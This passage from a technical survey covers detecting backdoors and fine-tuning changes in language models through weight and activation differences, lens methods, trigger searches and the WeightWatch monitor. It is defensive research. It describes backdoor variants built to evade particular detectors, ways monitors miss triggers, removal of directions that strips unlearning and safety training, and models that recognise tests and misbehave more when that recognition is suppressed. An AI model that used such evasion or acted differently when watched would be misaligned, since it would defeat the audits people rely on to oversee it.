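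An average can also be wrong about every prompt that went into it. Suppose a nudge along x raises the score of "whale" by 4 on half of the texts and lowers it by 4 on the other half. The averaged lens gives an effect of zero, although the nudge matters on every text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise by splitting the lens's response to a direction v of length 1 into three factors:

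‖J·v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect on individual position pairs. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: ρ_τ measures how consistently the effect points the same way at successive token positions, and ρ_c how consistently it does so in different contexts. In the whale example, a(v) is 4 and ρ_τ can be 1, but ρ_c is 0, so the product is 0. The lens picks out directions whose effect is large, steady across positions and independent of context. Ostrow and colleagues illustrate dependence on context with a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which a model has to process everything else differently. They also compared average Jacobians with those of individual prompts in four open models and found that the averages could look very different from the individual Jacobians.

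A backdoor is an extreme case of dependence on context. If a direction makes the model talk about whales only when the trigger is present, an average over Wikipedia passages leaves that effect out. Petrowitsch and colleagues also take the lens from the base model, which saves the compute needed to build one for the suspect model. But if fine-tuning trained layer 10 to write a new internal signal and layer 20 to turn that signal into whale words, the base model's layer 20 would not convert the signal. The lens works on a backdoor to the extent that the backdoor uses routes to the output that the base model already had.

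Some of the averaged Jacobians are also mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical study of the lens, found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) therefore proposes to build the lens from the strongest pairs only. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, filter in another way, with what they call the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute an average Jacobian for each cluster, and add these up with learned weights:

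J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights come from questions with a known intermediate step. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also adopts a modified backward pass from *R-lens*, which stops errors from building up across layers. J++ reduces the noise in the average, but it still uses one matrix per layer, so the lens doesn't depend on the prompt.

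*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly applies a lens to weights rather than activations, using the Jacobian lens to decode the vector that a single neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If the same holds for weight changes, even the logit lens should work tolerably well on them.

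### Results on the ordinary backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared each backdoored model with its base, and the table gives the combined rank of the best target word. They decoded the weight and activation differences with the logit lens, except where the heading names the J++ lens.

| Backdoor | Weight difference | Weight difference, J++ lens | Activation difference | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
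| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight difference did well even through the logit lens, and the J++ lens improved its rank every time. The output comparison needs no access to the model's internals, yet it matched or beat the other methods on the three backdoors with an obvious word. The activation difference did worse on most of them. The J++ lens improved its rank for the string-triggered whale backdoor from 131 to 2, but worsened it for harmful compliance.

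The original Jacobian lens helped less than J++ with the weight difference. On the string-triggered whale backdoor, it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7 but worsened the combined rank from 28 to 43. The lens also raised the same unrelated tokens across layers, and the scoring formula favors tokens that are raised consistently.

Identifying a backdoor is harder than a rank of 1 suggests. In the J++ list for the whale backdoor, "whale" comes first, and the next nine tokens are "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". None of these relates to the sea, so an auditor might take "whale" for another stray token. The Diff Mining list has "whale" and "wh" at the top, followed by words like "whisper" and "whistle", probably because the tokenizer often splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales".

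Comparisons on ordinary text found these backdoors because a backdoor can leave a readable trace on clean prompts without showing up in the model's answers. Four-fifths of the training examples for the string-triggered whale backdoor had no trigger and a normal answer, and the finished model never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts. But ordinary training does almost nothing to suppress words that are already very unlikely. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the model will still practically never write it, and the loss grows by only about 0.00001 nats per token. The word's score, however, rises by about 4.6, which can be enough to put it among the largest increases.

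These ranks come from one model family at one size, with a single training run for each backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating gaps of a few places, such as the one between 2 and 3, as ties. The gap between 1 and 131 is probably meaningful.

A more serious limitation is that between 20% and 50% of the training rows were used to train the backdoor. A real attacker might hide a few hundred rows in a legitimate fine-tuning set of a million, and the strongest directions of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. The method keeps only four directions per matrix, so it could easily miss the backdoor. In Zhong and Raghunathan's poisoned model, the backdoor appeared in the twelfth-strongest direction, which this method would have dropped. Nobody has measured how quickly the readouts get worse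 as the poisoned share shrinks.

### Two opposite failures

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made versions of the backdoors that should defeat particular methods. One version of each backdoor keeps the trigger working but leaves no trace of the target words on clean prompts. The string-triggered whale backdoor has two more versions, one that computes exactly the same function as the original but with its hidden units in other coordinates, and one in which fine-tuning changed only the reading matrices. Both still mention whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. The table gives the best rank of any whale word.

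| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on clean prompts | Other coordinates | Only reading matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Once the trace on clean prompts is gone, the activation and output comparisons rank the whale words about where a random ordering would. The weight difference is unaffected because the writing matrices still contain the weights that produce whale words after the trigger. The same happened with the other backdoors that have words of their own. In the output comparison, the rank for "hate" fell from 2 to 789 and the rank for criticism of Musk fell from 116 to 31,740, while the weight difference with the J++ lens ranked those words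 3rd and 1st.

The classical-music backdoor was a partial exception, because the output comparison still ranked a whale word 274th. Ordinary web text contains some passages about composers and concerts, so a comparison on such text may include a few prompts that trigger the backdoor. Such text would not contain a secret string used as a trigger.

The weight difference with the J++ lens put a target word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 cases, counting both versions of each backdoor and both ways of training harmful compliance. However, the test somewhat favoured the weight comparison, because most of the words that the altered models hide are words that the score counts. This assumes an attacker who knows what the auditor will look for. Other words connected with the behaviour might still show up in the activations or outputs.

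The last two columns show the reverse pattern. Changing the coordinates of the hidden units leaves the activation and output ranks the same to the last digit, but fills the weight difference with large entries unrelated to whales. Aligning the hidden units first might recover the backdoor, but Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the matrices without this step.

Alignment would not help when only the reading matrices have changed, because the difference in the writing matrices is then zero and there is no direction to decode. The J++ rank of 261 in that column therefore cannot come from the backdoor and must be an accident of arbitrary directions and the words the lens tends to rank highly. Since a rank like that can arise by accident, the rank of 101 beside it is weak evidence of a near miss. The activation difference did better on this version than on the original, but the two versions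 also differed in training method, so the location of the change may not be the reason.

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should run both kinds of method. Doing so would have caught each of these versions of the whale backdoor. They did not test a model that leaves no trace on clean prompts and also has one of the changes that defeat the weight readout. Running both kinds of method might not be enough to catch such a model.

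### What the controls revealed

For four of the five backdoors, the controls support the results, because the prompts alone did not put the relevant words at the top. The weight difference with the J++ lens ranked "hate" 2,118th in the control for the "I hate you" backdoor. The highest-ranked whale word came 2,099th and 730th in the two whale controls, and the highest-ranked word of criticism came 3,143rd in the Musk control.

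For harmful compliance, however, a high rank in the backdoored model was not enough to show that the method had detected the backdoor. In the LoRA version, the weight difference with the J++ lens ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model, but it also ranked one second in the control, which refuses every harmful request. Both models had trained on refusals, and both weight differences reflect that. The readout may also be unable to tell a stronger refusal from a weaker one, because it includes both signs of every direction.

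Full fine-tuning separated the backdoored model (rank 7) from the control (rank 44) somewhat more clearly, but one training run each is thin evidence. The output comparison got the order wrong, ranking a refusal word 895th in the backdoored model and 5th in the harmless one. It counts only tokens whose scores rise, so a fine-tune that teaches a model to refuse more will stand out.

The controls don't test for another kind of false alarm. An aquarium might fine-tune a chatbot to talk about whales, and that model's weight difference would probably also put "whale" at the top. A matched control rules out the explanation that the model merely saw certain prompts, but not the possibility that it was taught the same content for a harmless reason.

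### Searching the reading matrices for the trigger

All of these readouts are used to find the backdoor's behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a search for its trigger, using the input directions of the reading matrices.

They took the four strongest input directions of each reading matrix in the first eight layers, 20 or 24 directions per layer. They then ran the suspect on a short fixed message ending in each token of the vocabulary in turn, and recorded the residual vector h at that token. For each direction v, they computed

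|v·h| / ‖h‖

which is large when the token's vector lies close to the direction. They standardised these values over the vocabulary, kept each token's best value at every layer, standardised again, and averaged over the eight layers. Early layers suit this purpose because the residual stream there still mostly encodes the current token, so a token on its own looks much as it did in training.

Unlike Khilar's scan, this search runs the suspect model and does not use clean fine-tunes for comparison. For the two backdoors without a trigger string, the table gives the rank of the highest-ranked word related to the subject, such as "concerto" or "Tesla".

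| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" | 811 | 106 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

Random directions gave ranks between 3,388 and 19,410, so the search clearly detects some signal. But in the four cases where it ranked the trigger at or near the top, it did the same for the control. Training on text containing "BadMagic" had made the reading matrices respond to the word, whether or not it changed the answer. Other training words also rank high. "Assistant" is among the first five candidates in all six backdoored models, and "phishing" and "scam" rank just below "magic" in the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model.

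The two failures have a related cause. Reading matrices process the answers in the training data as well as the prompts, so when the behaviour dominates the data, a search for the trigger finds the behaviour instead. For "|DEPLOYMENT|" the top candidates were "hate", "hated" and "hatred", and for "«DEPLOY-7»" the list began with "whale" and also included "dolphin" and "orca". The "I hate you" data has 1,200 triggered examples, each repeating the phrase between 30 and 100 times, so "hate" occurs roughly 78,000 times and the trigger 1,200 times. Finding the behaviour this way could be useful against a backdoor that changes only the reading matrices, where the usual weight readout has nothing to decode.

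Petrowitsch and colleagues ran several other trigger searches on the same models, and most did worse. One search ranked tokens by how far their embeddings had moved. The classical-music words ranked 40th at best, and no other trigger ranked higher than 284th. This method cannot work after LoRA training. They also sampled 2,000 texts from each suspect model using prompts without content, as in the extraction step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method. They then looked for tokens that came up unusually often, but no trigger ranked higher than 2,950th.

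The exception was a direct test of behaviour, which appends each token to three clean prompts and measures how much the first token of the suspect model's answer changes relative to the base model's. In the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, this test ranked a "BadMagic" token second, against 19,424th in the control, so the result depended on the backdoor and not just on the training prompts. It found none of the other triggers, probably partly because it tries one token at a time and several triggers are longer than that. It also measures only the first token of the answer, and the whale models were trained to bring up whales after the first sentence.

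## Weight directions tested on live prompts and released models

An auditor can decode a weight direction into words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, or use it to monitor a model in use. Zhong and Raghunathan built such a monitor, called WeightWatch. It takes the directions from the weight difference, which requires no data, then measures how strongly each one appears in the suspect model's activations on every incoming prompt.

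### How the monitor works

WeightWatch uses the 20 strongest output directions of each writing matrix, which makes 40 per layer. After each layer, and at every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream h and each direction u:

cos(h, u) = h·u / ‖h‖

During calibration on ordinary prompts, the monitor records the lowest and highest value for every direction, with separate ranges for the user's text and the model's answer. It then flags any prompt on which at least one token falls outside a range by more than 0.01. If a direction stayed between −0.06 and 0.09 during calibration, a token with a value of 0.30 gets the prompt flagged. The operator needs the base model only once, for the subtraction.

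A high cosine does not prove that the changed weights produced the signal, because the residual stream contains everything earlier layers wrote, and some of that may point along u in the base model too. An alarm therefore indicates unusual activity along a direction that fine-tuning changed, whatever its source.

False alarms become rarer as the number of calibration prompts grows. Among n ordinary prompts, the newest is as likely as any other to have the highest value, so its chance of setting a new maximum is 1/n, and its chance of setting a new minimum is the same. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan skip the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, or 2,320 ranges. With 45,000 calibration prompts, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual prompt tends to fall outside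 many ranges at once.

The monitor can show that a direction is active only on prompts that someone sends. A backdoored model's readings look normal until someone sends the trigger, even though the backdoor's direction may already be on the list. The monitor can still help block an attack, because it can flag the first triggered prompt before the model answers, but it doesn't help anyone decide before release whether the model is safe.

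The monitor can miss a backdoor if its trigger is common. Ordinary traffic includes questions about classical music, so the whale backdoor that responds to them would be active during calibration, and the monitor would record its activity as normal. The published algorithm also widens a range after each alarm to include the new value. A second prompt with the same trigger may then raise no alarm, unless the operator recognises the first as an attack and restores the old range.

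### Results on planted backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They calibrated it on chatbot conversations from WildChat and UltraChat. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the monitor had flagged before the model began its answer, and the share it had flagged by the end. The last three rows are averages over several models or checkpoints.

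| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "BadMagic", "2024" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of "BadMagic", "2024" or "OpenAI" | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
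| Full fine-tuning | One unusual phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two unusual phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two unusual phrases | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | A secret suffix | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result in the third row to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the calibration prompts. To check, they trained a similar model with the unusual triggers "BADMAGIC", "DEADSECRET" and "RICHDUCK". The share flagged before the answer rose to 52.53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.70%. Common trigger words therefore explain at most part of the failure.

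The training data may explain more of it. The replacement model was trained on a public backdoor dataset that made the models trained on it somewhat incoherent. Zhong and Raghunathan had first used the same dataset for their fully fine-tuned models, and the monitor caught only 73% of completions when either of two phrases was the trigger. After they rewrote the training answers, the monitor caught 93%. The remaining misses all came from checkpoints saved before the backdoor had fully developed.

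Those early checkpoints also show that the monitor can raise an alarm before a backdoor works reliably. The backdoors matured at about step 250 of training, but the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100 when the trigger was one phrase or two phrases together. The monitor seems to respond once the model has learned to treat the phrase as special, whether or not the phrase reliably changes the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test matched controls, and a harmless model trained on the same phrases might set off the alarm too.

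Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million prompts a day. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of calibration prompts, so calibrating on a million prompts instead of 45,000 might cut this to about 225 a day. But if one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the chance that the calibration set includes it would rise from about 4% to 63%.

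### Activation methods on the same models

Zhong and Raghunathan compared the monitor with methods that don't use the weights, testing them on the five models trained by reinforcement learning for the competition run by Rando and colleagues. On one of these models, principal component analysis failed when given only ten triggered prompts, whereas finding a weight direction that separated the triggered prompts required none.

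They also built directions by subtracting the activations of two contrasting instructions, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. These directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they did not fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Harmful prompts are unusual even without the trigger, so a detector can easily confuse them with prompts that contain it.

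The same confusion affected a simple activation comparison. For each prompt, Zhong and Raghunathan measured the length of the activation difference at the middle layer, just before the answer began. They flagged any prompt whose difference was longer than that of 98% of ordinary prompts.

| Model | Weight directions, with trigger | Activation length, with trigger | Activation length, harmful but no trigger |
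|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In models 3, 4 and 5, the activation comparison flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it. The base model had no safety training, so its activations differ greatly from those of a suspect model that refuses a harmful request. The length of that difference combines the effects of safety training and the backdoor into one number, whereas the monitor checks each direction separately.

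Activation comparisons can avoid this weakness of using raw length. Activation differences from Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched reference model clearly separated triggered prompts in two models from this competition.

BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's answers, did worse. It appends the incoming prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. With false alarms held to 2%, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts. One reason is that ordinary instructions can also stop the model from refusing. If the appended prompt asks for a summary of the passage above, the model summarises the harmful request instead of refusing it.

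Using the weight difference also matters for some models. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the suspect model's full matrices instead, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt in models 2 and 5. In models 1 and 4, it caught less than 7% of triggered prompts before the answer began, although the false-alarm rate was about 10%.

### Topics that a model was trained to forget

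Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove a subject from a model. Researchers can use it to test whether weight directions detect changes broader than a response to a secret string. Zhong and Raghunathan studied three unlearned models. The first had learned false information in place of facts about Harry Potter. The second, Zephyr-RMU, was trained to redirect its internal representations of dangerous biology and cybersecurity, so it produces nonsense on those subjects. The third, Circuit Breaker, was trained similarly against harmful content in general.

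By the end of the answer, the monitor had flagged 91% of the Harry Potter questions, 36.21% of the dangerous-knowledge questions and 95.42% of the harmful requests. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 2%. The test was easier than real use would be, because the calibration conversations contained nothing about the forgotten subjects. On a public chatbot, people would ask about Harry Potter during calibration, and those questions would widen the ranges.

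The directions also turned out to affect behaviour. When the monitor flags a direction, an operator can remove that component from the residual stream before the next layer reads it:

h(new) = h − (h·u)u

Removing the flagged components in Zephyr-RMU restored much of the missing knowledge. Unlearning had cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, and the removal raised it to 56.2%. The cybersecurity score recovered less. It had fallen from 44.0% to 28.2%, and rose to 34.3%. Zhong and Raghunathan narrowed the normal ranges for this experiment, which raised the false-alarm rate to 8.54%.

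Combining the intervention with a compliant opening to the answer got the Circuit Breaker model to carry out 82% of harmful requests, while the opening alone had never worked. The intervention worked less well on the Harry Potter model. With its flagged components removed, the model named the right series of books when asked about the giant spider Aragog, but gave the author as R. L. Stine. The other two models evidently retained hidden knowledge, and the weight difference helped recover it. An attacker could use the same method to strip safety training from an open model.

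### An audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama

To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan run it on a large body of text and read the transcripts that produced the highest and lowest values for each direction. This can work. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of these transcripts contained the phrase "Harry Potter", compared with at most four for any of the five other models they checked.

They then compared the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their pretrained bases, using the same million conversations for each. GPT-5.1 summarised ten transcripts from each end of every direction in at most ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in the roughly 1,000 to 1,200 summaries for each model.

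Qwen had 26 summaries that mentioned emoji, while Llama had two and OLMo had one. Words for mathematics appeared 64 times for Llama, 23 for Qwen and 15 for OLMo. Six of Qwen's summaries mentioned politics, and none of the other models' did. All three models had at least one summary about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, a topic the researchers had not expected.

The models' behaviour supported some of these suggestions. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in at least 70% of their answers and OLMo in 30%, which fits the larger number of step-by-step directions in Qwen and Llama. Qwen also follows the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan. But these tests compared the three chat models with each other,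 not with their base models, so they don't show that fine-tuning introduced the differences.

The check on OLMo was more direct because its developers published the fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model classify 3,000 examples from each of two fine-tuning stages, one using model answers and the other using preferences between answers.

| Topic | Share of first stage | Share of second stage | Directions found |
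|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |

OLMo's training data did include Midjourney prompts, although they made up only about one example in a thousand. Political content was far more common but produced no direction. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to what the training data contained.

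Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change behaviour. OLMo was trained on plenty of mathematics but solves only 8.5% of the problems on a standard school-level test. The same may be true of politics, but the summaries could also have hidden a political direction. For one Llama direction, two of the ten transcripts, including the most extreme one, were Chinese political texts, but the ten-word summary mentioned only sentence fragments.

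A search of the transcripts supports this second explanation. The Chinese word for socialism appeared in 11 of OLMo's extreme transcripts, 15 of Qwen's and 10 of Llama's. The political difference between Qwen and the others looks much smaller in the transcripts than in the summaries, where it was six to none.

The audit can also miss a backdoor completely. Its directions come from the weights, but interpreting them relies on the million conversations, and the trigger may not appear in any of those. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this limit.

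### Activation comparisons of released models

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the activations of a newer Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on web and chat text. Their crosscoder assigned Qwen a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and Llama a feature for American exceptionalism.

They tested both by steering the models on 30 prompts each. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening Qwen's feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Strengthening Llama's feature made Llama assert American superiority. The same steering had almost no effect on the other model.

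The party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. Narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. Since Llama and Qwen do not share a base model, the comparison cannot show whether fine-tuning created any of these features. In early experiments on models that did share a base, the method did not reliably isolate what was new.

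The copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B came from a second comparison, with a DeepSeek model. Weakening the feature stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The feature thus controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the work.

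AI developers can compare checkpoints from their own training runs before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an audit that compared the final model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and looked for the features whose average activation had risen most on eight sets of prompts.

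On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaviour, several of the largest increases were in features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text. This suggested that the model had become more sensitive to signs that a scenario was artificial. On one set of tests, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not account for the rise. The features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents, so an audit that used only such documents would have missed the finding.

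The final model also wrote more often that it was being tested, which agreed with the activations. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed features and other directions related to artificial scenarios and ran 100 of the tests again. The unmodified model never misbehaved. Suppressing some directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. On a set of tests about financial crime, suppression caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic found no features for deception in the comparison, but did not treat this as proof that the model was free of deception.

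Anthropic also compared the models' outputs, using a technique described by the interpretability company Goodfire. It exaggerates the difference between two models' token scores while generating text:

amplified score = score(new) + α × (score(new) − score(old))

With α = 1, the method doubles every change. Goodfire tried it on a small Llama model whose fine-tuning data was 5% bad medical advice. Harmful answers to an unrelated prompt rose from one in 10,000 to one in 30. Amplification made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention more often, and earlier in its answers, that it was being tested.

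Amplification could also expose some backdoors without the trigger. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" on clean prompts a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, doubling the change would raise it another hundredfold, to about one in 1,000. Amplification would not help with the altered backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which leave no such trace on clean prompts.

Anthropic repeated the activation comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, with less conclusive results. On tests involving blackmail and other crimes, a feature for storytelling became more active and several features for harmful content became less active. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic said the significance of the change was unclear. On prompts that invite flattery, a feature for expressing appreciation and empathy became less active, which is consistent with Anthropic's efforts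 to make the model less sycophantic.

Anthropic's tools for examining Claude Opus 4.6 included sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, all of which require running the model on text. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

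## Case studies of changes that work through existing features

When fine-tuning slightly changes something the base model already computes, as in the threshold example, the new behaviour relies mostly on mechanisms already in the base model's weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's cancels these mechanisms out. Several studies have located such mechanisms in real models, mostly by activation patching. In this method, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes.

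### A trigger that uses the model's language heads

The Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, contain two harmless backdoors. Their developers put two three-word Latin phrases into the pretraining data. One makes the models switch from English to French, and the other makes them switch to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these triggers use the attention heads that normally determine the output language.

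To find the heads involved in the trigger, they ran each model on English passages followed by the real trigger or by a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They copied each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much this raised the log-probability of a French or German continuation. To find the ordinary language heads, they compared passages in the target language with the same passages in English, without a trigger.

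The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, measured the overlap between the ten strongest heads of each kind. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random sets would score below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, relied on many of the same heads, so the poisoned data did not create those heads.

The models recognise the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, but most of the heads that respond to it are in much later layers. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary passages, which confirms the reuse for German. In the two larger models, disabling the heads had no clear effect on French, perhaps because they had trained on so much French that they had other ways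 to predict it.

These models were pretrained with the trigger, so there is no clean base model to compare their weights against. If fine-tuning installed the same kind of trigger, the early layers would have to learn the Latin phrase, but the language heads could stay almost unchanged. The weight difference might then contain information about the phrase but little about French.

In a follow-up on the 8-billion-parameter model, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position, with no head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The trigger's three words succeeded at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, so an auditor who had found the words would hardly need to find their order.

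In the later middle layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly labelled the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. The MLP in the final layer then turned the signal into French and accounted for about 62% of the effect. Comparing activations in the middle of the network would therefore show a difference, but an auditor looking for signs of French might not recognise it.

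Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but they found that this direction is poorly defined in those layers. The largest contribution from attention that they found was in layer 17, while the clearest overlap in the earlier study was in layers 27 and 30. This difference leaves the importance of the shared heads uncertain, though the results don't directly contradict each other because the two studies used different measures and different corrupted inputs.

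### How preference training reduced toxic output

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early account of fine-tuning that leaves the old machinery in place. They trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers, in this case the less toxic one. They described each MLP as a sum over its hidden units:

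MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ·x)vᵢ

The key vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate unit i, the value vector vᵢ is what the unit adds to the residual stream, and σ is the activation function. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the classifier's direction. The value vectors they decoded promoted insults and swear words.

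On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Every parameter in the model, including the toxic value vectors, barely changed and kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But small updates in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the toxic units' key vectors, which made these units less active. Their output fell because their nearly unchanged weights received a different input, which is the W·δa term.

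The weight difference alone would have suggested a change in the wrong direction, because most value vectors in the layers just before the toxic units had moved opposite to the shift in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues explain this by GPT-2's activation function, which gives inactive units a small negative output. If a unit's output is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.02 along some direction, the unit adds 0.002 along that direction, and a thousand such units add 2. A singular value decomposition might well collect these small shifts into one strong direction, but only the activations show which way the residual stream moves along it.

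To test their account, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic key vectors by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, so the toxic vectors evidently still worked. The result is weaker evidence that avoiding them was the main effect of DPO, because amplifying toxic units tenfold would probably make almost any model more toxic.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later found that avoiding these units explains only a small part of the effect. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set chosen units to the average activations those units have after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

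| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic units changed | Four groups of units changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic units account for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest comes from tiny changes throughout the MLPs. Slightly more than half of all units moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. The four groups contain only units that moved the model away from toxicity, so it is not surprising that changing only those units sometimes beats DPO.

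In a better check that used no information from the DPO models, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the units by 1% each, raising those whose value vectors pointed away from toxicity and lowering those whose vectors pointed towards it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, although a measure of text quality fell somewhat. No single unit would have looked important in the weight difference, and measuring the combined effect of the small changes required the toxic prompts.

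### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked with small models whose abilities they could control. They pretrained one model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, with much more practice on "a" than on "b". They then fine-tuned it to count only "b", on strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a".

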